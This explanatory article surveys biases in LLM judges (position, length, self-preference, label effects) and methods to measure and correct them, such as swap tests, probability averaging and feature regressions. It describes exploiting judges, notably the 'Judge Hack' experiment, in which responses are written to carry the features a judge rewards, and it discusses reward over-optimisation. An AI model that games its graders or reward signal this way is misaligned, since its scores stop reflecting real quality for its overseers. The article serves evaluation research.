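# Exploiting and correcting the biases of LLM judges

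## What an LLM judge does and when a preference counts as a bias

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores responses to a query, whether other models or people wrote them. Developers use LLM judges because open-ended answers are hard to grade by rule. For example, a travel blog post has no reference answer to check it against, and metrics that count overlapping words do badly on such text. Human raters can grade the post, but they are slow and expensive. A language model can read it and give a verdict and a reason.

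### Formats and uses

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives an instruction, a query and two responses, and picks the better response or, if the instruction allows it, declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it scores a single response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced prompts for both formats that later studies still build on. The pairwise prompt tells the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants. The model writes a short explanation before its verdict. The pointwise prompt lists the same qualities and asks for a rating from 1 to 10.

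One example is a query about business etiquette in Japan. One response covers bowing, business cards, punctuality, dress, language, gifts and dining. The other leaves out dress and language but adds advice on meetings and indirect communication. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, picked the response covering dress and language on the grounds that it was more detailed and better organised. Under pointwise scoring, GPT-4 would score each response in a separate call, perhaps giving one an 8 and the other a 7, and a program would pick the response with the higher score.

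The choice between the formats often depends on cost. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 comparisons per query, and among twenty it takes 190, whereas pointwise scoring needs only one call per model. But pointwise scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they may shift when the developer replaces the judge model. For questions with a known solution, Zheng and colleagues also tried including a reference answer in the prompt.

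Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed chat models by a rating computed from 42,000 anonymous human votes, by GPT-4's scores on a question set called MT-Bench, and by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A later benchmark, described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), used no new human votes. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 hard prompts with those of a fixed baseline model.

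Developers also use judges to choose between versions of their own model, where a judge's preferences can matter a good deal. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MT-Bench score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They took this to mean that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, without teaching it much else.

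Developers also use LLM judges in training, alongside reward models. They train a reward model on preference data to score responses, and usually use its scores to train another model. In the recipe in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers teach a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. A reward model scores each response separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, and the response with the higher score wins. An LLM judge can also supply the preferences in place of people. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective and warns that training can over-optimise it. A quirk in the signal that would make a leaderboard somewhat less accurate can become a regular behaviour of a model trained on it.

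*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) groups people, LLM judges and reward models together as preference mechanisms, because each can take a query with two responses and select one. This lets researchers ask which features of a response make each mechanism more likely to select it.

### Win rate and human agreement

The win rate of a response or model is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counted as half a win:

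win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

A model with 50 wins, 20 ties and 30 losses has a win rate of 60% if each tie counts as half a win, and 62.5% if ties are dropped. Published figures use both conventions, so two win rates are comparable only if they use the same one.

Human agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the response that people preferred. Zheng and colleagues used it as the central measure in the study that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. When several people had voted on a pair, agreement was the probability that the judge's verdict matched that of a randomly drawn voter. Six models answered the questions, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on the answers. On the first turn, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time and the raters agreed with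 one another 81%, against 50% for guessing. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing.

The result did much to establish LLM judges. The two agreement rates it compares are not quite comparable, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix, though readers often take the result to mean that GPT-4 agreed with people better than people agree with each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so agreement among people is one third, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three voters. A fairer ceiling is how often the majority vote matches an individual rater, which was 90% on the first turn without ties, compared with GPT-4's 85%.

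The 85% figure also excludes the harder cases. Removing ties cut the first-turn votes from 1,343 to 859, and the discarded votes included pairs on which GPT-4 had changed its verdict when the responses were swapped. Agreement was about 70% when the two models were closely matched and approached 100% when they were far apart in quality, so a benchmark with many lopsided pairs will make its judge look better than it is.

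Later figures for agreement with humans vary widely with the task. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), the small model gpt-5-nano judged answers to engineering and cooking questions and agreed with human annotators on 62% to 80% of the pairs without ties. The annotators agreed with each other on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs, though the sample was only 60 items per subject. Advertising in chatbot answers has proved much harder to judge. The best single untuned judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, matched only 48% to 50% of human labels when a tie was one of three options. The tie option itself can account for part of such a shortfall. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on just 4.25% of queries and often chose the opposite winner from the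 one people chose.

### The first named biases

Zheng and colleagues also named three biases and tested for them in LLM judges from 2023. One is position bias, a tendency to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When they reversed the order of the two answers on Japanese etiquette, GPT-4 switched to the other answer and again said it preferred the one with more detail. On pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46%, and Claude-v1 24%.

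"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for a preference for length using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased the list items without adding information, and the rephrased items were placed before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 9%. This is a clean test of bias because the padding adds no useful detail.

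The evidence that judges favor their own output was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the models had this bias.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the list to twelve biases with its test suite, CALM. Besides position, length and a judge's preference for its own output, CALM covers famous model names, claimed majority opinion, irrelevant remarks, overlooked errors in reasoning, fake citations, emotional tone, group identity, instructions to reason step by step, and the knowledge that an answer has been revised.

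Such a list goes out of date quickly. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of the CALM tests on two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. Reversing the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce for the two older judges, and at most 6 for any of the newer ones. The 2026 judges penalized padded answers, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded them. Sensitivity to emotional tone and citations had not weakened.

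### When a preference is a bias

Every judge has to prefer some qualities in an answer. The prompt by Zheng and colleagues explicitly asks for detail, so a judge that favors the more detailed of two answers may just be following the prompt. Bias here means a systematic gap between what a judge rewards and what it should reward under a stated standard.

Suppose people pick the more detailed of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A judge that also does so 60% of the time has no bias regarding detail. A judge that does so 85% of the time gives detail too much weight. At 50%, detail makes no difference to the judge's verdicts, so it gives detail too little weight and is biased in the other direction. The answers must be otherwise equal because detailed answers may also be more accurate, and a judge that rewards accuracy will then look as if it rewards detail. Researchers therefore try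 to estimate the weight of one feature with the others held fixed. The difference between the judge and people must also be systematic to count as a bias. A judge that errs at random is unreliable, but its errors favor no kind of response, so a writer can't exploit them.

The verdict "biased" therefore depends on the standard, and studies in this field use three.

**Consistency with itself.** A judge should not change its verdict when only something irrelevant has changed. Most CALM tests use this standard, which has the advantage of needing no human votes. When Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same comparison twice, it returned the same verdict 99.8% of the time. After they rewrote one of the answers in an emotional tone, only 69.9% of the verdicts stayed the same. Somebody still has to decide which changes are irrelevant. Lukassen and colleagues point out that an emotional rewrite can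 make an answer less clear, and that a judge which marks down an invented citation may be right to do so. Consistency is also weak evidence that a judge is good, since one that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, measures a judge's consistency separately from the distance between its scores and the human average. It found that a single LLM judge varied far less from run to run than the human graders varied among themselves.

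When the standard is **human preference**, the researcher compares the judge's choices with people's choices on the same pairs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* did this for three language models on more than 27,000 pairs. The models favored refusals of sensitive requests more often than people did, preferred detail and formality in academic advice, and tended to reject legal advice to take active steps such as calling the police. None of these preferences is absurd in itself, but they count as biases under this standard because people weighed the same features differently. The quality of the standard depends on the people who set it, and even fairly similar people disagree, as the 81% agreement among the MT-Bench raters shows.

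When a question has a right answer, a judge can give consistent verdicts that most people agree with and still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it the answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 verdicts, it accepted a wrong answer as correct, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. When the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

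Whether a judge counts as biased depends on the standard it is measured against. Calderon and colleagues cite a study of 29 features by Li and colleagues, in which people responded to politeness and to agreement with their own stance, while LLM judges put factuality and safety first. Such a judge overweights factuality if the standard is human preference, but if the standard is correctness, the fault lies more with the people. Correcting the judge towards human preference may make it better at predicting what users will like but worse at identifying what is true. A claim of bias should therefore name its standard, which in this field is usually human preference.

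Calderon and colleagues tested whether someone who knows which features a judge rewards can write responses that it prefers, and whether the same kind of knowledge can make its verdicts agree more closely with people's. In an experiment they call Judge Hack, they instructed language models to write responses with the features a given judge rewards most, then checked whether that judge preferred them. In another, Tie Break, they took pairs on which a judge had contradicted itself when the order of the responses changed, and asked it to decide again by the features that matter most to people.

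Knowing the weights a judge gives to features of a response is enough to exploit it. Correcting it also requires knowing the weights people give to the same features, and those can vary with the kind of query. Exploiting a judge successfully does not show that it is biased, because people who read the same pair of responses might pick the same one.

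## Measuring how often a judge contradicts itself

### The swap test

A swap test checks whether a judge keeps its verdict when only the order of the responses changes. The judge reads a query with response A first and response B second, and picks one. In a separate call, it reads the same prompt with B first. If it picks the same response both times, the verdicts agree. If it picks the first response in both calls, or the second in both, it has chosen A once and B once, and the pair is a position flip. The position flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. Many papers instead report the share that don't flip and call it position consistency.

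*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) counts a tie in one order and a winner in the other as inconsistent, so a prompt that allows ties gives a judge more ways to contradict itself. Some researchers record a flip as a tie, while Calderon and colleagues count it as half a correct answer when they compute human agreement.

Flip rates vary widely, even for a single model. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-1.5-Flash flipped on 21.3% of pairs with a plain prompt, 32.1% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 10.7% when it included ten worked examples. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports flip rates on 1,120 pairs of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the small open model Llama3-8B-Instruct.

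Newer judges still flip on some material. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four current models compared computer-generated scenes of hands manipulating objects. Claude Opus 5.5 flipped on 20.0% of 120 pairs, and two other judges flipped on 16.7% and 11.7%. Lukassen and colleagues found smaller order effects in the 2026 judges they tested, so a judge's flip rate on one set of pairs may not carry over to another.

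### Order effects and random variation

A language model usually samples its output, so it can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Some of the flips in a swap test come from this random variation rather than from order. To separate the two effects, a researcher repeats the same prompt without swapping.

Shi and colleagues sent each prompt three times to each of 15 judges. Their measure, repetition stability, is the average share of repeats that gave the most common verdict. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 had a stability of 0.97 and a position consistency of 0.82, which suggests that the order of the answers affected its verdicts. But the two figures are on different scales, because a judge that tossed a coin would have an expected stability of 0.75 over three repeats and an expected position consistency of only 0.50.

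A short calculation puts stability and flip rate on the same scale. Suppose a judge picks A with probability p on every call, whatever the order of the answers. Its expected stability over three repeats is 1 − p(1 − p), and the chance that two calls disagree is 2p(1 − p). Random variation alone should therefore produce a flip rate of about 2 × (1 − stability). The table applies this to four of the judges on MT-Bench.

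| Judge | Repetition stability | Flips expected from random variation | Flips observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% |

Subtracting the expected flips from the observed ones slightly understates the effect of order, because chance can reverse a verdict that order has already reversed, making the pair look consistent. Lukassen and colleagues allow for this in their formulas. If f is the share of verdicts that change after the swap and r the share that change on repetition, the share that order alone would reverse is (f − r) / (1 − 2r). For GPT-4 in the table, this is 0.12 / 0.88, or about 14%.

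Even without repeats, a flip rate above 50% shows that random variation can't be the only cause, because random variation alone produces a rate of 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used this bound on four open models. Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, which is too many for random variation alone but consistent with a judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen, 47.3% and 42.1%, were compatible with either explanation.

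Repeating the same prompts is a poor test of a judge on its own. Of the 16 judges compared in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most stable on repeated prompts, with a score of 0.992, but it was also among the most biased by position. Its agreement with the correct answers in JudgeBench was the third lowest.

### A small model of position bias

A simple model shows how order turns a mild preference into a contradiction. Let d be the quality gap the judge perceives between the two responses, positive if A seems better. Let b be its position bias, positive if it favors whichever response comes first. The model works in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when the probability p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it:

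log-odds of choosing A when A comes first = d + b

log-odds of choosing A when A comes second = d − b

If d = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the log-odds are 0.6 with A first, so the judge chooses A with probability about 0.65. With A second, the log-odds are −0.2 and the probability is about 0.45. A judge that always gives its more probable verdict therefore picks A in the first call and B in the second. The average of the two log-odds is (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.2, which is d. The position bias cancels because it raises A's log-odds by 0.4 in one order and lowers them by 0.4 in the other.

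If the judge samples its verdicts, this pair will flip in 51.5% of swap tests. Without position bias, it would still flip in 49.5% of them, so the flip rate alone is weak evidence of bias on a close pair. The direction of the flips is better evidence. The judge picks the first response in both calls 35.5% of the time and the second response in both calls 16.0% of the time, whereas without bias the two rates would be equal.

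Real judges can strongly favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 contradicted itself on 908 comparisons of text summaries. It chose the response shown second both times in 794 of these, and the response shown first both times in only one. Its fitted position term was −2.35, where a negative value means a preference for the second response. The term was −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

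*DIAL* (2026) also fitted a position effect for each judge and found that the effects differed in size and sign and broadly tracked the judges' swap-inconsistency rates. Leaving position effects out of a model that ranks candidates from judges' verdicts can distort the ranking. When *OSCAR* (2026) added a position effect to such a model, the top-ranked candidate on MT-Bench changed.

### Why flips gather on close pairs

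In the small model, a judge that gives its more probable verdict flips only when the position bias is larger than the quality gap. Flips should therefore be more common on close pairs, as Shi and colleagues found. They measured the gap as the distance between 50% and a model's win rate against a fixed opponent, and consistency rose with this distance. Part of this relation is built into the measure, because a flip counts as half a win. A model whose comparisons all flipped would have a win rate of exactly 50% and would appear to match its opponent. Their comparison between judges avoids this problem, and it also showed more position bias on pairs where the 15 judges disagreed.

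Close pairs are hard to correct because the verdicts contain little evidence about which response is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, where each pair has a reference verdict. With A first, the judges matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip, but on only 47–51% of those that did. When a pair flips, one verdict must be right and the other wrong, so accuracy over both orders is always 50%. The 47–51% result shows that the verdict with A first was no more reliable than the other, so always keeping it would be no better than choosing at random.

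The possible gain is also modest. If the judge flips on 20% of pairs and a method resolves 60% of those correctly, agreement with human labels rises by 2 percentage points compared with counting each flip as half an agreement. People are likely to disagree on close pairs too, which makes the human labels less certain.

A judge may change its choice when two responses swap places, even if it can identify a clear reason to prefer one. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between original machine learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in only one of the two orders. When the more capable models chose correctly in these cases, their explanations identified the flaw more than 86% of the time (92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6).

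### Contradictions across formats and across pairs

A swap test checks one pair in one format. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines two inconsistencies that appear only when a researcher combines several verdicts.

**Score-comparison inconsistency** is a disagreement between a judge's pointwise scores and its pairwise comparison of the same responses. For example, a judge may give A a 4 and B a 3, then choose B or declare a tie when comparing them directly. Giving both responses the same score and then choosing a winner also counts. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs with this inconsistency.

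**Pairwise transitivity inconsistency** involves at least three responses. The judge may prefer A to B and B to C, yet fail to prefer A to C. It may also rate A equal to B and B equal to C, but pick a winner between A and C. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of groups of a given size that contain at least one such violation. Ratios for different group sizes are not comparable, because larger groups have more chances to contain a violation. Four responses form four trios, while five form ten.

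Both problems come partly from discarding information. A five-point scale gives the same score to responses of somewhat different quality. In pairwise comparisons, researchers usually run the swap test and record every flip as a tie. Wang, Song and colleagues traced most of the transitivity violations to ties. Their remedy, TrustJudge, keeps the probabilities behind the judge's verdicts.

For pointwise scoring, TrustJudge has the judge score each response on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100. It takes the probability the model assigns to each possible score and rescales these probabilities so that they sum to one. It then averages the scores, weighted by these probabilities, and converts the average to the original range. Two responses that would both have received a 4 can now differ by a fraction of a point.

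To compare responses A and B, TrustJudge runs the judge on both orders and records the probabilities it assigns to a win for A, a win for B and a tie. It adds each outcome's probabilities across the two orders, matching them by response instead of by position, and returns the outcome with the largest total. In the worked example, which has no tie option, A's probabilities of 0.65 and 0.45 add up to 1.10 and B's to 0.90, so A wins. An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the judge model.

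The table shows results for four judges on questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries. The pairwise figures use the version that adds probabilities. Exact match is the share of comparisons that agree with human-checked labels.

| Judge | Conflict ratio, before → after | Non-transitivity, groups of four | Non-transitivity, groups of five | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
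| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% → 29.15% | 32.42% → 8.07% | 54.69% → 17.76% | 72.06% → 78.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% → 23.75% | 20.26% → 3.79% | 37.03% → 8.46% | 75.67% → 81.68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% → 14.89% | 7.23% → 1.94% | 15.22% → 4.40% | 80.42% → 81.61% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% → 22.60% | 11.70% → 2.83% | 24.33% → 6.01% | 78.67% → 81.51% |

Transitivity improved far more than agreement between scores and comparisons. After the remedy, GPT-4o's scores still conflicted with its comparisons on more than a fifth of pairs. The gains in exact match need careful interpretation because this measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the label has a winner, so a method that declares fewer ties will gain even if it breaks them at random. For the strongest open judge, Llama-3.1-70B, the gain was only 1.19 points.

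### Scoring from the judgement distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, but its text output contains only one score. With the usual settings for judging, that score is the mode, the most likely one. The mean is the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a judge scores two responses from 1 to 9. For the first, it assigns a probability of 55% to 8, 40% to 9 and 5% to 7. For the second, it assigns 55% to 8, 35% to 7 and 10% to 6. The responses tie if we compare their modes, which are both 8, but the means of 8.35 and 7.45 show that the judge clearly favours the first.

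*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods with four judge models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 labelled pairs, and on the MT-Bench pairs where all human raters agreed. A tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows the results for pointwise scoring without step-by-step reasoning.

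| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Ties account for nearly all of the mean's advantage over the mode on RewardBench. Taking the mode of GPT-4o's scores produced ties on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the right response 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a point, using the mean on these pairs adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points of the 4-point gain. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used a finer scale, with 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o's tie rate under the mode rose from 17% to 20%.

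Asking the judge to reason before scoring often made the mean less useful. Once the model has written out an argument for one score, it puts most of the probability on that score, so the probabilities no longer reflect its earlier uncertainty. Reasoning lowered the mean's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench from 79.3% to 72.7%. In pairwise comparison, however, this small model did better with reasoning.

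The same approach recovers information from position flips. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of responses in both orders, with ties allowed. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Combining the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. The two procedures give the same result whenever the verdicts agree, so the improvement came from pairs with inconsistent verdicts. A judge may lean strongly towards A in one order and only slightly towards B in the other, and the verdicts alone don't show that difference.

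### The baseline for feature-based correction

Averaging over orders and scoring from the distribution require access to the judge's probabilities, but no knowledge of what the judge rewards. They are therefore the baseline that any correction using features has to beat, including the one Calderon and colleagues apply to position flips. Counting every flip as half a correct answer gives a weaker baseline.

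These methods leave a judge's other biases in place. In the worked example, suppose the perceived gap of 0.2 in favor of A consists of +0.5 because A is longer and −0.3 for everything else. Averaging over the two orders removes the position bias, and the judge picks A consistently. If people give length no weight and otherwise see the responses as the judge does, their gap is −0.3 and they prefer B. Further swaps and repeats will keep favoring A. A researcher can discover that length decided the verdict only by measuring the features of the responses and estimating how much weight the judge gives to each.

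## Finding the features a judge rewards

### Why the judge's explanations are not enough

LLM judges often give reasons for their verdicts. Reading these reasons is the simplest way to learn what a judge rewards, provided they name what influenced the verdict. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether they do in *The Silent Judge*. They took 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of everyday questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, and added to the prompt a one-sentence label for each response. Some labels dated the response to 1950 or 2025. Others attributed it to a human expert, a human author, a language model or an unknown source. They then swapped the labels, left the responses in place, and asked the judge again.

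When labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, GPT-4o picked the first on 72 of the 100 ELI5 pairs. With the labels swapped, it picked the first on 42, so at least 30 verdicts depended on the labels. The same swap changed Gemini-2.5-Flash's count by 16 on these pairs but by only 4 on the stories. Swapping the labels "human" and "language model" changed its count on the stories by 22. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations, which cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

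The prompt made the judge unlikely to mention the label. It required the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have guided the choice, and for ELI5 it instructed the judge to consider correctness and clarity. A judge that reasons first, as in the prompt by Zheng and colleagues, might sometimes cite the label. Still, anyone who relied on these explanations would have concluded that the judges rewarded clarity and ignored dates. A judge's choices over many pairs are better evidence of what it rewards than the reasons it gives.

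### Regression on a fixed list of features

To infer from a judge's choices which features it rewards, a researcher describes how the two responses in each pair differ and fits a model that predicts the choice from those differences. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to people and 32 language models, using 29 features. Twenty-one features, such as clarity, politeness, humor and length, apply to any response. Five, such as support for an opinion the user has expressed, apply only to certain queries. The other three are the absence of minor, moderate and severe errors.

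The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two models at once and pick the better response. Li and colleagues sampled about 5,200 single-turn pairs across ten kinds of task and a group of unsafe queries, and used the visitors' votes as the human preferences. They asked each language model for its choice in both orders of the responses and averaged the log-probabilities, which cancels position bias as the previous section described.

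GPT-4-Turbo then rated both responses on most features from 0 to 3 and counted their errors, while a program counted the words. For each feature, Li and colleagues recorded +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if the two were equal. Each pair thus became a row of 29 values, f₁ to f₂₉, and the regression gives each feature a weight w:

log-odds of choosing A = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₉f₂₉

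In the small model of position bias, d stood for the whole quality gap that a judge perceives. The regression splits d into one contribution per feature. Suppose clarity has a weight of 0.4 and A is clearer than B but otherwise equal. The log-odds are 0.4, and the probability that the judge picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%. If A also does worse on a feature with a weight of 0.3, the log-odds fall to 0.1 and the probability to about 52.5%. A negative weight means that the feature makes the judge less likely to pick an answer.

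Li and colleagues estimated the weights with Bayesian logistic regression, starting from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. Most kinds of task had only 400 pairs, and this assumption keeps chance patterns in so little data from producing large weights, though it also shrinks some real ones. For most judges, the fitted regressions predicted about 80% of the choices.

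People and GPT-4-Turbo differed most clearly on errors. When two responses differed only in their number of severe errors, people preferred the one with fewer 62.86% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo preferred it 76.19% of the time, averaged across all task types. Those rates correspond to log-odds weights of about 0.5 and 1.2. None of the other 31 models exceeded 65.27%. For moderate errors, the figures were 52.45% for people and 58.00% for GPT-4-Turbo, and minor errors made almost no difference to either. People also marked responses down for admitting that the model could not do something, especially when the query was unsafe.

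Part of the gap on errors may come from how Li and colleagues measured it. GPT-4-Turbo labeled the errors in the responses and was also one of the judges. If it labeled an error that wasn't there, it would probably find the same error when judging and vote against the response, while people would see nothing wrong. That would make GPT-4-Turbo appear to weigh errors more heavily and people less. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85.1% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had found, so such mistakes were a minority but not rare.

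Judges can also be compared by their weights. The average correlation between two models' weights was 0.83 among models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and 0.88 among those with more than 30 billion. The average between a model from the smaller group and one from the larger group was 0.74. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers. Training a model further to follow instructions changed how strongly it expressed its preferences more than it changed the preferences themselves.

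### Letting a model propose the features

With a fixed list of features, researchers can only test what they already suspected. Li and colleagues suggested automatic discovery as an improvement, and Calderon and colleagues built a four-stage method for it.

The data consisted of 800 pairs in each of eight domains. Five domains came from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations. Software questions came from Stack Overflow, safety questions from the PKU dataset, and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. Half of the pairs were used to discover features, and the other half to fit and test the regression.

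In the first stage, Gemini-1.5-Pro read the pairs in batches of five and proposed ten features per batch that might explain why one response won. In many batches, the pairs shared a topic or a type of task, which helped reveal domain-specific features. Gemini kept suggesting the same general features, such as helpfulness, so half of the prompts included an instruction to avoid ten common ones.

The winner and loser labels came from human preferences. When Calderon and colleagues used Gemini-1.5-Flash's choices instead, most of the proposed features were the same. They suspect that the proposing model bases its features mainly on the content of the responses and makes little use of the labels. If so, the first stage produces features that describe the responses, and only the later regression can show which of them matter.

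The second stage removed duplicates from up to 3,000 proposals per domain. A program flagged proposals that shared a word stem, such as "relevance" and "relevancy", and a language model decided whether they meant the same thing. This left 624 features. Calderon and colleagues treated the 75 that had appeared in at least four domains as shared, and the rest as domain-specific. The model then defined what high and low scores on each feature meant.

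In the third stage, Gemini-1.5-Pro turned each pair into a feature vector, a list with one number per feature. It first picked out the features relevant to the query, and all others received a zero. For the relevant ones, Calderon and colleagues tried two kinds of value:

- **Comparison.** Gemini sees both responses and gives +1 if the first fits the definition better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they fit equally well. It does this in both orders, and contradictory labels become 0.
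- **Score difference.** Gemini scores each response separately from 1 to 7, and the value is the first score minus the second.

To check Gemini's labels, six people labelled 400 comparisons each. The average agreement between them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa with their majority vote was 0.33, and Gemini passed a statistical test for whether a model can replace human annotators. Gemini thus did about as well as the people, but the low agreement among them suggests that many of the features have no clear right answer.

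### Weights for all domains at once

The fourth stage is the regression. Calderon and colleagues could have fitted one set of weights for all domains, but then a feature that matters only for recipes would get lost. Eight separate regressions would each have had too few pairs. Their hierarchical multi-domain regression combines the two. The weights for domain d are

β(d) = b + s(d)

where b is a vector of weights common to all domains and s(d) is the deviation for domain d. If confidence has a shared weight of 0.10 and a deviation of −0.04 for legal questions, its weight on legal questions is 0.06. A feature that belongs to only some domains has no shared weight.

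For a pair with feature vector x, the predicted log-odds that the first response wins are z = β(d)·x, the sum of each weight times its feature value. The label y is +1 if the first response won and −1 if the second did. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yz)), measures how badly the prediction missed. With z = 0.4, the loss is 0.51 if the first response won and 0.91 if it lost. Write L(d, w) for the total loss over the pairs of domain d when the regression uses the weights w. The method then chooses b and all the s(d) to minimize

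Σ over d of [ L(d, b + s(d)) + α L(d, b) ] + λ₁‖b‖₁ + λ₂ Σ over d of ‖s(d)‖₁

The first loss rewards accurate predictions within each domain. The second, which Calderon and colleagues call the shared loss, rewards accurate predictions from the common weights b alone. Without it, b could predict poorly while the deviations compensated, and it would be of little use in a new domain. The constant α, which they set to 1/8, controls the importance of the shared loss. When they left the shared loss out, average accuracy on unseen domains fell from 77.2% to 75.9%.

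The last two terms are sparsity penalties. ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in b, so every nonzero weight adds to the total that the method minimizes. A weight stays nonzero only if it improves the predictions by more than it increases the penalty, and many weights end up at exactly zero. Larger values of λ₁ and λ₂ leave fewer features in the explanation. With hundreds of features and 400 pairs per domain, a regression without these penalties would fit a lot of noise.

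### From weights to lift

Calderon and colleagues report the effect of a feature as its lift, the relative increase in the probability of winning when the value of the feature rises by one and all others stay the same. If σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the probability at log-odds z and β is the feature's weight, then

lift = [σ(z + β) − σ(z)] / σ(z)

For a small weight, σ(z + β) is approximately σ(z) plus β times the slope of σ at z, and that slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). Substituting this gives

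lift ≈ σ(z)(1 − σ(z))β / σ(z) = (1 − σ(z))β

The lift still depends on the pair through σ(z). But Calderon and colleagues include every pair a second time with the responses reversed, which turns a probability of 70% into 30%. The average of σ(z) over the data is therefore exactly one half, and the average lift is about 0.5β, or 50β as a percentage. Since β = b + s(d), this average lift is the sum of a shared part, 50b, and a domain part, 50s(d).

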